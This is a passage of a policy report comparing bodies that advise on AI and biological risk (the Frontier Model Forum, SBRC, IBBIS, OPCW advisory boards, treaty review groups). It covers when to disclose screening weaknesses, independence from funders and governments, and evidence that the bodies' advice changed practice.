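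It can also lead readers to credit a recommendation to the wrong body. Gopinathan and colleagues describe a technical meeting at WHO whose 2016 report recommended taxing sugary drinks. Such reports are not formal WHO recommendations, but WHO promoted this one widely. Readers could easily make a similar mistake with NTI's framework for managed access, which is not the forum's agreed position.

### Openness and safe handling

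The bodies also differ in what they could do with dangerous knowledge, for example if a researcher discovered a new way for AI-designed sequences to escape DNA screening.

The forum's evaluation group could not discuss the discovery until someone had lawfully published it. The Frontier Model Forum's six companies could warn one another at once if their models were involved, but their agreement would not require them to tell a DNA supplier or a health ministry. SBRC's members could repair their screening programs together before anyone announced the weakness. The treaty's Review Group, which can include 180 or more experts, would be the wrong place to describe the weakness before it was repaired, although every government represented there would have an interest in knowing about it.

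SBRC's practice gets problems fixed quickly, but it leaves outsiders exposed to dangers they have not heard about. Secrecy most harms countries with few laboratories, because they cannot repeat the work to find out what others know. Forman and colleagues argue that advice under the treaty should reach all states parties and the wider community, because openness builds trust.

The conflict is usually about timing more than principle. The people who can repair a weakness need the details immediately, while governments need to know that it exists and how serious it is. Other scientists need enough detail to check the finding once the weakness is repaired. A deadline matters because an organisation embarrassed by a weakness may keep finding reasons to wait. SBRC or IBBIS could adopt a time limit like the one the Frontier Model Forum has suggested for evaluators.

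Some knowledge, such as a method for making a pathogen more transmissible, will stay dangerous after any fix, so no disclosure deadline is suitable for it. A small group of cleared reviewers is probably the best available check.

### Inside knowledge and conflicts of interest

Gopinathan and colleagues interviewed 35 senior WHO staff about running scientific committees. They concluded that a fully independent committee is autonomous from the institutions that convene or fund it, those that employ its members and those that receive its advice.

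By that standard, the Frontier Model Forum has no independence, because the same six companies pay for it, employ its board and receive most of its advice. The OPCW's board is more independent, although the Director-General both appoints its members and receives their reports. Ties to governments are a concern as well as commercial interests. Revill and colleagues cite research by Katie Smallwood, who found that some members of that board had kept or formed very close relationships with their countries' delegations. A rule that covers only shareholdings would not address those relationships.

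A completely independent body excludes the people with the power to act. WHO's staff described having to balance involving these people against protecting the integrity of the scientific process. A body can do this partly by deciding when each group takes part. Companies are most useful at the start, when they can supply evidence and explain what is feasible, and at the end, when they have to put the advice into practice. Their presence is hardest to justify in between, when members decide what the evidence means.

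Whether companies should help to write a body's output also depends on whether outsiders can check it. DNA companies and software makers can reasonably help to write SBRC's definitions, because anyone can run the resulting test sequences through several programs and look for errors. There is no such test for a judgement about how much risk the public should accept, so if AI developers wrote that judgement, outsiders could not tell whether it reflected the evidence or the companies' interests.

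### Documents issued and practices changed

Most of these bodies have produced documents, but few can show that anyone acted differently afterwards. The table separates signs that people have noticed or used a product from signs that they have changed what they do.

| Product | Signs of notice or use | Signs of changed practice |
|---|---|---|
| Forum's 2025 statement | NTI presented it at a treaty meeting | None reported |
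| NTI's metadata standard and managed access framework | No named company uses the standard | None reported |
| OPCW board's advice before its AI work | The Director-General replies formally to each report | Britain changed how it implements the treaty |
| OPCW report on AI, March 2026 | Too early to judge | Too early to judge |
| UN panel's report, July 2026 | A UN meeting open to all states hears its findings | None reported on biology |
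| Work by IBBIS and SBRC | American officials run tests under an agreement with IBBIS | Not yet measured among suppliers |
| Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement | Members say they exchange weaknesses and jailbreaks | Members used it to write guidance on biological questions, with no public figures on the effect |
| Government network's testing guidance, July 2026 | Too early to judge | Too early to judge |
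| INHR's and IDAIS's texts | The UN has posted INHR's | Similar government policies, with no proof of influence |

The clearest example of advice changing policy comes from chemistry. In 2016 the OPCW's board answered a question about the molecular structure of chemicals, which Forman and colleagues describe as seemingly remote from policymakers' everyday concerns. The answer led the United Kingdom to update how it applies the chemical weapons treaty at home. The board gave officials with legal duties a precise answer they could use, though it identified no new weapon or threat. This is only one case, and scientists sympathetic to such boards chose it, but it fits the view that narrow advice is more likely to be used than a broad warning.

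In biology, the work on DNA screening has come closest. Suppliers updated their software after the Microsoft study of AI-redesigned proteins, largely because the finding went to the people who could fix the problem. The White House policy may well change more behaviour than any voluntary text has, though IBBIS is only partly responsible for it.

Timing alone can't prove that a body influenced a government, since the government may already have been planning what the body recommended. Better evidence would be an official document that cites the recommendation, a draft that changed after a briefing, or a difference between organisations that received the advice and similar ones that did not. Forman and colleagues propose asking states to report what they did with the advice they received. This would take little effort and help the scientists write more useful reports.

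DNA screening is well suited to a stricter test because IBBIS's map of suppliers already provides a baseline. IBBIS could recount the suppliers with visible screening a year after the American policy takes full effect, and compare suppliers that sell to federally funded American laboratories with those that do not. If only the first group had improved, the improvement would be due mainly to the American rules. Improvement among the others would suggest that free software and voluntary standards had also helped.

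Even that count would measure only whether suppliers have adopted screening, and a supplier can install the software and ignore its warnings. To find out whether suppliers now refuse orders they used to fill, researchers could, with suitable safety precautions, repeat the earlier exercise in which a fictitious organisation placed suspicious orders.
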